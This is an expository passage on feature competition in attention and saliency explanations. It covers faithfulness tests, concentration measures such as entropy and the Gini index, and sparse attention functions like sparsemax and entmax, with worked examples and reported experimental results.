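# Making features compete in attention and saliency maps, and whether the explanations become more faithful

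## What it means for features to compete, and when an explanation is faithful

A neural network that classifies film reviews or X-ray images combines thousands of numbers into one output, which doesn't show which parts of the input mattered. Researchers commonly use two kinds of score to find out. Attention weights are numbers, one for each item of the input, that the network computes and uses to form a weighted sum of the items' internal representations. A saliency map is a set of scores, one for each feature, that researchers compute from the network after training, usually from its gradients. A feature is one unit of input that can receive a score, such as a pixel, a word, or a column of a table.

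Attention weights and saliency scores both tend to spread over many features. A review of two hundred words yields two hundred attention weights, typically all above zero, and a saliency map of a photograph can look like noise with a brighter patch somewhere. Several techniques therefore make features compete, so that when one gains weight, others lose the same amount, until a few hold most of it. The resulting explanations are easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful to the model.

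### Attention weights and saliency maps

Take the four-word review "The film was wonderful". The classifiers that Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe as typical of the attention debate read the words in sequence and build a vector, the hidden state, at each position. A small sub-network gives each hidden state a raw score e, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into weights:

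α_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

Suppose the raw scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1.95. Their exponentials are 1, 1, 1 and about 7, so the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. If the last raw score, the one for "wonderful", rises to 3, its weight rises to 0.87 and the other words get about 0.04 each. Softmax is therefore already a mild form of feature competition, because the weights always add up to one. An exponential is never zero, so every word gets some weight, but replacements such as sparsemax can give a word a weight of exactly zero.

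The weight of 0.7 applies to a hidden state rather than a word, and Bastings and Filippova point out that the hidden state at one position may already contain information from the others. The weights also have no sign, so they don't distinguish evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* that the most heavily weighted item can work against the prediction, so that removing it makes the model more confident.

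A saliency map can rank the same inputs differently depending on which score it uses. For example, the model f = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ takes two table columns as input and outputs 2.6 when x₁ is 0.2 and x₂ is 4. A column's gradient score is the rate at which the output changes with that column, which is 3 for the first column and 0.5 for the second. The gradient-times-input score multiplies each rate by the column's value, which gives 0.6 and 2.0, so the second column ranks higher. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Bastings and Filippova call the first sensitivity (how much a change in the input would change the output) and the second saliency (how much the input contributed to this particular output).

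In a deep network, the gradient is accurate only near the given input, so gradient-times-input is an approximation. The network represents each word as a vector, so a word's gradient score is the length of its gradient vector, and its gradient-times-input score is the dot product of the gradient vector and the word vector.

### Faithful, plausible, well placed, stable

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model's output depends on. It is plausible to the degree that it looks right to people, whether or not the model works that way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the two must be kept separate. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation. A convincing explanation that misdescribes the model may be the worst case, because the judge believes it.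 Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need one. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs.

Localisation, the share of a saliency map that falls inside a region people have marked as relevant, measures one kind of plausibility. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, because most of the sick patients in its training data came from that hospital. A map with all its weight on the label would lead an engineer to this fault but have a localisation of zero, while an unfaithful map with all its weight on the lungs would have perfect localisation.

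In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) found this kind of split in real models. They assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the words that support the right answer, and scored the words of each text in three ways: by attention, by gradients, and by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered copies of the input. Attention matched the human markings best on five of the seven datasets. On all seven, however, deleting the words that attention ranked highest changed the prediction less than deleting the top words of either other method. In MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, these deletions lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.036 for attention, 0.029 for a random ranking and 0.213 for LIME. The split did not appear in the other two datasets, where LIME led on both counts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models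 with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem that researchers can approach only through proxies.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone perturbs the input slightly or retrains the model with another random seed. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) measures stability under input changes as the largest or average distance between the explanations of nearby inputs that get the same prediction. A method that always returned the same bright disc in the middle of the image would score perfectly on this measure, even though its output would not depend on the model.

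*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats stability as a prerequisite for faithfulness, while Bhatt and colleagues list it as a separate criterion. Treating the two as separate is safer, at least for retraining, because two training runs can produce equally accurate models that use different features. Identical maps would then be wrong about at least one of the models.

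### Testing faithfulness by altering the input

The simplest test, leave-one-out, deletes one feature at a time, or sets it to a neutral value such as zero, and records the drop in the output. In the two-column example the drops are 0.6 and 2.0, the same as the gradient-times-input scores, as they must be for a linear model with zero as the neutral value. Leave-one-out can miss features that substitute for each other. If a model outputs the larger of two columns and both equal 1, deleting either alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

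Erasure tests start from a finished explanation and remove or restore features in the order of their scores. Two of them, which DeYoung and colleagues put into standard form, need only a list of the top features:

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the listed features)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(listed features alone)

Here p is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. A high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score are evidence that the explanation is faithful. Suppose the model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the full review above, 0.50 for the review without "wonderful", and 0.85 for "wonderful" alone. The one-word explanation then has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

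Deletion and insertion tests apply the same idea to the whole ranking. A deletion test removes features from the top down and records how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred input, restores features in the same order, and records how fast the output recovers. The score is the area under or over the curve. DeYoung and colleagues shorten the procedure by using only five cutoffs, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, and averaging the results. Bhatt and colleagues draw random groups of features and correlate the sum of each group's importance scores with the change in output when that group is set to its neutral value.

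These tests can disagree about the same explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four features whose output is 20 when all four are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so leave-one-out favours features 1 and 2. The other tests prefer other pairs:

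| Features listed | Output with only these | Sufficiency (low is better) | Output without these | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 19 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |

Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflict to an ambiguity in the explanation. A list of features can mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and an evaluator has to decide which meaning applies before judging whether the explanation is true.

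Comparing one method with another does not help much either. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared five explanation methods on two kinds of text model in *Order in the Court*. The average rank correlation was 0.27 between methods (1 would mean identical rankings) and 0.17 between those methods and attention. They concluded that agreement does not measure quality unless the true ranking is known. One reason is that two methods can measure different things and therefore disagree, as in the four-feature case.

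Erasure has other weaknesses. For example, the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) inflated erasure scores without changing task performance.

### Testing faithfulness by scrambling the model

The randomisation check changes the model but not the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two versions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, the tester computes a map from the trained network, then replaces the learned weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputes the map at each stage. In the second, the tester trains a new copy of the network on the same data with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compares its maps with those of the network trained on the true labels. A map that describes what the model learned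 should change in both cases. In the two-column example, the gradient scores are the weights themselves, so changing the weights changes the map.

Some methods failed badly. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced nearly the same picture whether the weights were trained or random. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures very similar to some saliency maps. Plain gradients passed, but gradient-times-input was harder to judge because the outline of the object stayed visible while the signs of the scores changed.

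The check is still used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, reports that gradients and gradient-times-input pass and guided backpropagation fails, but cautions that results vary with the network and the dataset. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the check only as a complementary diagnostic, citing later work on its shortcomings. A map that passes depends on the model's weights, but its scores may still be wrong.

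### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which an explanation's total weight falls on a few features. Bhatt and colleagues measure it by converting the scores into shares and taking their entropy, H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, where each share p_i is the absolute value of a score divided by the sum of all the absolute values. Low entropy means high concentration. Dividing H by the logarithm of the number of features gives normalised entropy, which ranges from 0 to 1. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for document-reading models, uses normalised entropy to compare inputs of different sizes.

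The Gini index, familiar from statistics on inequality of wealth, runs the other way: high means concentrated. With the shares in ascending order, the formula that Hurley and Rickard (2008) give in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* is

G = 1 − 2 Σ_k p_(k) · (n − k + ½) / n

For the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the large weight contributes 0.25 to the entropy and each small one contributes 0.23, for a total of 0.94. Dividing by ln 4 (1.39) gives a normalized entropy of 0.68. For the Gini index, the multipliers for the weights in ascending order are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The three small weights contribute 0.1875 and the large one 0.0875, which sum to 0.275, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.275 = 0.45.

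| Weights on four features | Normalised entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

When one of n features has the entire score, the Gini index is 1 − 1/n, so its maximum is 0.75 for four features and 0.999 for a thousand. Comparing values across inputs of very different lengths therefore requires care. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen sparsity measures against six requirements, and only the Gini index met them all. They also warn against counting the non-zero scores, because a tiny score then counts as much as a large one.

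### Where competition can enter

| Place | What happens | Does the model change? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention function | A replacement for softmax gives some items zero weight inside the network | Yes |
| Selector on the inputs | One network chooses a subset of the features, and a second predicts from that subset alone | Yes |
| Training loss | Training penalises spread-out saliency maps as well as wrong predictions | Yes |
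| Finished map | Someone thresholds, sharpens or compares the scores after training | No |

Making features compete only after the map is computed leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so it cannot reduce accuracy or make the model simpler. Suppose a map gives four features scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Squaring the scores and rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, which raises the Gini index from 0.25 to 0.42 but keeps the ranking the same. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion and insertion use only the ranking when the number of features at each step is fixed, so all four return exactly the same values for the new map, even though it looks cleaner.

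Some ways of processing a finished map can change how it ranks features, and therefore the test results, without changing the model. For example, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes classes compete for each feature, which stays in a class's map only if that class scores it higher than the other classes do.

Making features compete during training produces a different model, and the explanations then apply to that model. A bank that retrains its credit model with a penalty on spread-out maps may get shorter explanations for future decisions, but those explanations cannot show why the old model refused earlier loans.

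The case for competition is strongest when unused features get exactly zero. People can check a list of five words, but they can't take in a map with thousands of small scores, however accurate it is. If the words left off the list had no influence, the list is complete as well as short. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) measures both properties, using the number of non-zero scores to measure complexity and a metric built on the features that score exactly zero as one indicator of faithfulness. A selector comes closest to this ideal. DeYoung and colleagues call such models inherently faithful because the second network never receives the words that the first one left out.

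Jacovi and Goldberg would require a test before accepting any such description, and there are reasons for caution wherever competition is introduced. A selector may process the whole input before selecting features, so its selection shows what the second network received but not why those features were selected. An attention weight of zero removes a word's hidden state, but information about the word can remain in neighbouring hidden states.

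A measure of concentration can't reveal the error either. Hurley and Rickard require any such measure to stay the same when the coefficients are reordered, so a map with all its weight on the wrong feature gets the same Gini index as one with all its weight on the right feature. If a model depends equally on four features, the faithful map is flat, with a Gini index of zero.

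## Attention functions that give most features zero weight

Replacing softmax is one way to make features compete harder during training. Softmax weights have a fixed total, so words already compete for weight, but none of the weights is ever exactly zero. Even a word with a weight of 0.000001 contributes to the weighted sum. Several replacements keep the fixed total but can give low-scoring words a weight of exactly zero.

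If three words have raw scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, their exponentials are 2.72, 2.23 and 1.11. Softmax divides each exponential by their sum, 6.05, to give weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. In the formulas below, z_i is the raw score of item i, and its weight is p_i rather than α_i because the literature on these functions reserves α for a parameter.

### Sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, defined sparsemax as the valid set of weights that lies closest to the raw scores:

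sparsemax(z) = the p that minimises Σ_i (p_i − z_i)², subject to p_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i p_i = 1

Weights that are nonnegative and sum to 1 form the probability simplex. For three items, it is a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and every point on its edges has at least one zero. Euclidean projection maps the attention scores to the closest point on the simplex, which is often on an edge or at a corner.

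In the example, the scores add up to 1.9, which is 0.9 more than the weights should. Subtracting 0.3 from each score is the smallest change that removes the excess, but it leaves (0.7, 0.5, −0.2), and a weight can't be negative. The third weight is therefore zero, and subtracting 0.4 from each of the other two scores gives weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Their squared distance from the raw scores is 0.33, compared with 0.50 for the softmax weights.

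The general rule follows from a standard constrained minimisation, with a multiplier τ for the fixed total and a multiplier μ_i ≥ 0 for each lower bound. Halving the squared distance and setting its derivative to zero gives p_i = z_i − τ + μ_i, where μ_i can be positive only if p_i is zero. An item with positive weight thus has p_i = z_i − τ, and an item with zero weight has a score no higher than τ. One formula covers both cases:

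p_i = max(z_i − τ, 0)

The items with positive weight are the support. If there are k of them, the fixed total requires τ = (sum of their scores − 1) / k. What remains is to find the support, which takes four steps:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest: 1.0, 0.8, 0.1.
2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k × (the k-th score) exceeds the sum of the top k scores. For k = 2, 2.6 exceeds 1.8. For k = 3, 1.3 does not exceed 1.9, so the support has two items.
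3. Compute the threshold: τ = (1.8 − 1) / 2 = 0.4.
4. Subtract the threshold from every score and clip negative results to zero: 0.6, 0.4, 0.

The condition in step 2 checks that the lowest-scoring member of the support still exceeds the threshold that it helps to set.

With two items, sparsemax gives all the weight to the higher-scoring one once its score is ahead by 1. Softmax gives that item 0.73 at the same lead, and still gives the other item 0.007 when the lead is 5.

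### Entmax, sparsegen and fusedmax

Softmax and sparsemax are solutions to two versions of one problem, as Niculae and Blondel (2017) showed in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*. Each picks the weights that maximise the average score plus a bonus for spreading out:

maximise Σ_i p_i z_i + H(p)

Without the bonus, the top-scoring item would get all the weight. If H is Shannon entropy, the entropy used to measure concentration, the solution is softmax. If H is the Gini entropy, ½ Σ p_i (1 − p_i), the solution is sparsemax. (Gini entropy is high when weights are spread out, whereas the Gini index is low.) Sparsemax can give items zero weight and softmax cannot, because the two entropies have different slopes near zero. As a weight approaches zero, the slope of Shannon entropy grows without limit, so the solution always gives every item some weight. The slope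 of Gini entropy is never more than ½, so an item with a low enough score gets zero weight.

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, filled in the range between the two with a family of functions called α-entmax. The bonus is a Tsallis entropy, and the solution again has a threshold:

H_α(p) = Σ_i (p_i − p_i^α) / (α(α − 1))

p_i = max((α − 1) z_i − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

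The family approaches softmax as α approaches 1 and equals sparsemax at α = 2, and every α above 1 can produce exact zeros. *The Explanation Game* (2020) describes 1.5 as a popular choice. At that value the weight is the square of max(z_i/2 − τ, 0). In the example the halved scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05 and the threshold τ is −0.227, so the weights are 0.727², 0.627² and 0.277², or 0.53, 0.39 and 0.08. The third word's weight would reach zero only if its raw score fell to about −0.51, whereas under sparsemax it is zero at any raw score of 0.4 or below. Peters and colleagues gave an exact sorting algorithm for α = 1.5, where the threshold solves a quadratic equation. For other values they approximate the threshold by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain it.

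A second control comes from Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*. Their function, sparsegen, rewards large individual weights directly:

sparsegen(z) = the p in the simplex that minimises Σ_i (p_i − g(z_i))² − λ Σ_i p_i², with λ < 1

Here g is any function applied to each score. If g leaves the scores unchanged, the result is sparsemax(z / (1 − λ)), which is ordinary sparsemax at λ = 0. At λ = 0.5 the scores double and the weights become 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and at λ = 0.8 the first word gets all the weight. A negative λ shrinks the scores and spreads the weight more evenly, so at λ = −1 the third word's weight rises from 0 to 0.07.

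The network learns the raw scores and can enlarge or shrink them, so neither α nor λ fixes how many words get nonzero weight. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) make this point about α in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, which adds entmax to the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

Fusedmax, from Niculae and Blondel, favours unbroken runs of words. It adds a penalty on differences between neighbouring weights:

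fusedmax(z) = the p in the simplex that minimises ½ Σ_i (p_i − z_i)² + λ Σ_i |p_{i+1} − p_i|

This λ is unrelated to the one in sparsegen. Niculae and Blondel proved that the problem can be solved exactly in two steps. The first smooths the scores by minimising the same expression without the simplex conditions, and the second applies sparsemax. With λ = 0.1, their default, smoothing changes the example scores to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and sparsemax then gives weights of 0.55, 0.45 and 0. With λ = 0.2, the first two weights merge at 0.5 each. A companion function, oscarmax, also merges weights, but regardless of position.

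| Function | Weights for scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.45, 0.37, 0.18 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.53, 0.39, 0.08 |
| Sparsemax | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 |
| Fusedmax, λ = 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

Niculae and Blondel illustrate the difference with a premise about a band playing on stage while the audience dances, and the hypothesis "No one is dancing". Fusedmax selected the segment "band is playing". A phrase is easier to read than scattered words, but the equal weights within it come partly from the penalty, so they don't show that the words had equal scores.

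### How an early loser can stay shut out

Gradient descent changes a raw score according to how the loss responds to it. Let v_i be the rate at which the loss changes with the weight p_i. The gradient that reaches the raw score is then

softmax: p_i × (v_i − Σ_j p_j v_j)

sparsemax: v_i − (average of v over the support) for items in the support, and 0 for all others

α-entmax: s_i × (v_i − Σ_j s_j v_j / Σ_j s_j), where s_i = p_i^(2−α) in the support and 0 outside it

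Under softmax, the gradient signal to a feature weakens as its weight shrinks, whereas under sparsemax it is equally strong for every feature with nonzero weight and zero for the rest. Peters and colleagues note that the weights (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) have the same sparsemax derivatives, and they suggest that other values of α may give more informative gradients.

Suppose the third word is useful, so that giving it more weight would lower the loss, as when v = (0, 0, −1). The gradient on its score is −0.15 under softmax and −0.23 under 1.5-entmax, so the next training step raises the score in both cases. Under sparsemax the gradient is zero. The word's hidden state also gets no gradient through the weighted sum, because that gradient is proportional to the word's weight, which is zero.

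If the scores were free parameters, plain gradient descent would never give the excluded word weight again. The sparsemax gradients for the two leading words' scores add up to zero, so each step raises one score by as much as it lowers the other. Their sum stays at 1.8 and the threshold stays at 0.4. Once the two scores reach 1.4 and 0.4, the first word has all the weight and the gradients for all the scores are zero.

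In a real network, the scores depend on shared parameters. Martins and Astudillo compute them all with one small sub-network, using the same parameters at every position and for every sentence. A word that gets zero weight in one sentence may get positive weight in another, and the gradient it receives there changes its score in both. Updates from other words can also change the scores. In the example, the third word returns to the support if its own score rises above 0.4 or if the leaders' total falls below 1.2.

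Two common training techniques can help a word with zero weight regain some. Weight decay shrinks the network's parameters, which tends to draw scores together. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step, which can lift a word over the threshold by chance. These effects follow from the formulas, and neither guarantees that a useful word will regain weight.

Starting with dense attention and sharpening it later is safer, and some networks do this when they can learn α. Correia and colleagues let every attention head (one of several attention functions that work in parallel in each layer) learn its own α between 1 and 2. Most heads became denser at first, and some became sparser after about a thousand training steps. One head's α fell to about 1.3 before ending near 2, which made it one of the sparsest. They suggest that dense attention may help while the network is still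 uncertain.

### An entropy penalty on softmax

A designer can also keep softmax and add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction loss + β × H(p), with β > 0

H is the entropy of the attention weights, so the penalty grows as the weights spread out. Gradient descent on the penalty changes each raw score in proportion to β p_i (ln p_i + H), which is positive for weights above e^(−H) and negative for weights below it. In the example, H is 1.04 and e^(−H) is 0.35, so the penalty raises the first two scores and lowers the third.

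The push to lower a low-scoring word's weight weakens as the weight gets smaller, and the weight never reaches zero. A short list of words therefore requires a cutoff, and the words below it still influenced the output a little. But every word keeps some gradient from the prediction loss, so none is completely excluded from training.

The penalty also applies only during training. The network learns to produce uneven scores on the training data, but it can still give flat weights on an unfamiliar input. Sparsemax applies its threshold to every input, although it too returns equal weights when the scores are equal.

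A network can reduce the penalty by scaling up its scores, without changing how it ranks the words. Tripling the scores in the example changes the softmax weights from 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18 to 0.62, 0.34 and 0.04. Moving the penalty inside the attention function also only rescales the scores. If the bonus in the maximisation above is (1 − c) times Shannon entropy, with c below 1, the solution is softmax(z / (1 − c)). This is softmax at a lower temperature, so every weight is still positive, and getting zeros requires a different kind of entropy.

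### Accuracy in the original experiments

The papers that introduced these functions, from 2016 to 2019, found little difference in accuracy on sentence-pair inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither), translation, summarisation and word inflection (producing "drawn" from "draw"). BLEU scores measure the overlap between a machine translation and a human one, and higher is better.

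| Source | Task | Softmax | Sparsemax | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martins and Astudillo, 2016 | Inference, % correct | 82.08 | 82.20 | |
| Niculae and Blondel, 2017 | Inference, % correct | 81.66 | 82.39 | Fusedmax 82.41 |
| Laha and colleagues, 2018 | French to English, BLEU | 36.38 | 36.73 | Sparsegen 37.27 |
| Laha and colleagues, 2018 | English to French, BLEU | 36.00 | 35.78 | Sparsegen 35.78 |
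| Peters and colleagues, 2019 | Inflection, % correct | 93.15 | 90.98 | 1.5-entmax 92.32 |
| Correia and colleagues, 2019 | English to German, BLEU | 26.02 | | 1.5-entmax 25.89, learned α 26.93 |

Most of these gaps are too small to rank the functions. In 2016 Martins and Astudillo found sparsemax slightly ahead on the test data, but softmax ahead on the development data by 82.86 to 82.52. A year later Niculae and Blondel followed the same method, and their softmax model scored 0.42 points lower than the 2016 one, more than half the advantage they report for fusedmax. In their translation tests on ten language pairs, every function scored within one BLEU point of the best. Fusedmax did somewhat better on summarisation, beating softmax on every overlap measure.

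Laha and colleagues (2018) tested softmax with a tuned temperature as a control. It scored 36.63 BLEU from French to English, close to sparsemax, and 36.08 from English to French, the best result of any function they tried. Some of the gain from sparse functions may therefore come from adjusting how sharp the weights are rather than from setting some of them to zero.

The inflection row shows that sparse attention can lower scores. When Peters and colleagues (2019) trained on about 10,000 examples per language with softmax as the output function, sparsemax attention scored more than two points lower than softmax attention. With 1.5-entmax as the output function, the gap shrank to 0.3 points (94.05 against 94.36). With only about 1,000 examples per language and a softmax output, sparsemax attention scored 0.6 points higher. The effect of sparse attention thus depends on the rest of the model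 and the amount of data.

Sparse attention functions give weight to far fewer words. When the models of Peters and colleagues translated from German to English in 2019, softmax attention covered 24.25 source words on average, 1.5-entmax 5.55 and sparsemax 3.75. In a separate test on the same language pair, with the output function held fixed, sparser attention raised accuracy very slightly. Someone inspecting such a model therefore has about four to six words to check for each translated word instead of 24, with no visible loss of quality. But accuracy can't show whether the translation depends on those words.

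The Transformer results of the same year suggest that some attention heads should be sparser than others. When Correia and colleagues let heads learn α, many stayed fully dense while others became very sparse, particularly in the encoder. They concluded that entirely sparse Transformers may be suboptimal. Training ran at 90 per cent of softmax speed with α fixed at 1.5 and at 75 per cent with a learned α.

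### Long contexts since 2025

Recent work on entmax is mostly about long inputs, where softmax's inability to give any word zero weight is more harmful. Suppose one word has a raw score of 3 and all others have 0. Softmax gives it a weight of 0.17 among 100 words but only 0.002 among 10,000. Sparsemax and 1.5-entmax give it all the weight at either length. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, the normalised entropy of softmax weights approaches 1 as the input grows, whereas entmax weights can stay concentrated.

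Entmax with a fixed scale has the opposite weakness. It may discard too many items as their number grows, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to widen. To correct this, Vasylenko and colleagues created ASEntmax, which multiplies the scores by a factor of the form δ + β(log n)^γ that each head learns from the content and the input length n. They compared it with softmax, plain 1.5-entmax and SSMax, a softmax whose scores also grow with input length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on inputs many times longer than those in training.

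| Task and length relative to training | Softmax | SSMax | 1.5-entmax | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling values paired with keys, 64× | 97.8 | 98.3 | 92.7 | 99.6 |
| Recalling values paired with keys, 1,024× | 3.0 | 26.7 | 9.3 | 95.3 |
| Reversing a sequence, 4× | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 | 96.4 |
| Finding a passkey in a long text, 8× | 0.8 | 75.2 | 1.2 | 97.4 |

Zero weights explain only part of the improvement. Plain entmax did worse than softmax on recall at 64 times the training length, and on the passkey task rescaling helped far more than zero weights did. On the reversal task, the improvement came from the zero weights. ASEntmax, which combines zero weights with rescaling, performed best in every comparison.

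The passkey result comes from language models with 420 million parameters, which Vasylenko and colleagues trained on texts of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). On short texts, all four functions performed about equally. On text from a collection of research preprints, at eight times the training length, softmax had a perplexity of 12.71 and plain entmax had 10.07. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. These models are small by current standards, so the results don't show whether the advantage holds in models as large as commercial ones.

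Half of the heads in these models subtract from the raw score a penalty that grows with distance. Under softmax, this only reduces the weights of distant tokens, but combined with a threshold it produces a hard cutoff. A zero weight in such a head may therefore reflect the token's distance rather than its content.

For years, entmax was too slow to compute easily in practice. Softmax can accumulate its normalising sum in one pass over the scores, while entmax has to solve an equation for its threshold. *AdaSplash* (2025) introduced a faster solver and GPU code that often matched the speed of FlashAttention-2, a highly optimised implementation of softmax attention. Its successor, *AdaSplash-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), first sorts the scores into a coarse histogram small enough for the GPU's fastest memory. The histogram gives an estimate that never exceeds the true threshold,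 so this stage keeps every item that should get nonzero weight. One or two further steps then usually find the exact threshold.

The program skips every block of the attention table that contains only zeros, both in the forward pass and when it computes gradients. Skipping these gradients saves computation, but it can also keep a feature that gets zero weight early in training from regaining any. Gonçalves and colleagues report that training steps are at least as fast as with FlashAttention-2 once more than about 60 per cent of the blocks are empty, which often happens with long inputs. Their entmax models matched softmax models on short texts and did substantially better on long ones.

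## Whether sparse attention points to the inputs the model uses

Sparse attention gives weight to only a few positions in the text. The hidden state at each position usually depends on other words too, so these positions do not necessarily show which words the model used.

### How a word with zero weight can still matter

Most experiments on this question use an LSTM, a network that processes words in order and computes each hidden state from the current word and the previous hidden state. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) makes a second pass from the last word to the first and joins the two results at each position, so every hidden state can contain information from the whole text. Each layer of a transformer also combines representations from different positions.

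A simplified linear model gives an idea of how much the mixing matters. Suppose a share s of each hidden state comes only from the word at its own position, and the rest comes in equal parts from all n words of the text. Then

effective weight of word j = s × α_j + (1 − s) / n

If attention puts all its weight on the last position in "The film was wonderful" and there is no mixing (s = 1), "wonderful" has an effective weight of 1 and the other words have 0. With s = 0.2, "wonderful" has 0.4 and each of the others has 0.2, so the effective weights have a Gini index of only 0.15, compared with 0.75 for the attention weights. Replacing softmax with sparsemax concentrates α but does not directly change s, which depends on how the network computes its hidden states. Real networks mix words unevenly and nonlinearly, so no single value of s describes them.

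The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began in 2019, with softmax attention. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) recount the main exchanges in *Staying True to Your Word*. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not correlate with other measures of feature importance. They could also replace a trained model's weights with very different ones, some of them concentrated on irrelevant words, and get the same prediction. Serrano and Smith removed hidden states in order of attention weight, highest first, and often had to remove a large fraction before the prediction changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the original weights aren't wrong just because others also work, and that ordinary training seldom produces the misleading ones.

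Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, repeated both kinds of tampering. When they pushed a BiLSTM's attention weights away from their original values and kept the rest of the network fixed, accuracy on IMDb film reviews fell from 0.90 to 0.76, which fits poorly with the idea that the weights hardly matter. When they trained a new network to use different weights, accuracy stayed at 0.90, even though the new weights differed from the old by 0.67 on a scale whose maximum is 0.69. They infer that the new network moved information to other hidden states. If so, a high weight shows where a network stores information about a word, which may not be at the word's own position.

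### Sparse attention and word importance

None of the 2019 papers tested sparse attention, and Meister and colleagues examined whether it would change the results. They trained a BiLSTM and a two-layer Transformer on three binary classification tasks: the sentiment of IMDb reviews, the sentiment of single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and the topic of posts from 20 Newsgroups. Each network used softmax, sparsemax or sparsegen, whose parameter λ controls the sparsity.

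They scored each word's importance by gradients and by leave-one-out, and expressed each score as a share of the total over the text. They scored the hidden states in the same two ways, then used Kendall's tau to compare all the scores with the attention weights. Kendall's tau checks, for every pair of items, whether two rankings put the same one first. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. Each cell below gives the average for softmax, then for sparsemax.

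| Attention compared with | Network | Importance measure | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | BiLSTM | Gradient | 0.77 → 0.98 | 0.78 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| Hidden states | BiLSTM | Leave-one-out | 0.79 → 0.98 | 0.70 → 0.99 | 0.49 → 0.98 |
| Hidden states | Transformer | Gradient | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| Hidden states | Transformer | Leave-one-out | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.05 → 0.15 | 0.16 → 0.25 |
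| Words | BiLSTM | Gradient | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.45 |
| Words | BiLSTM | Leave-one-out | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.35 → 0.34 |
| Words | Transformer | Gradient | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.72 → 0.67 |
| Words | Transformer | Leave-one-out | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.05 → 0.14 | 0.33 → 0.30 |

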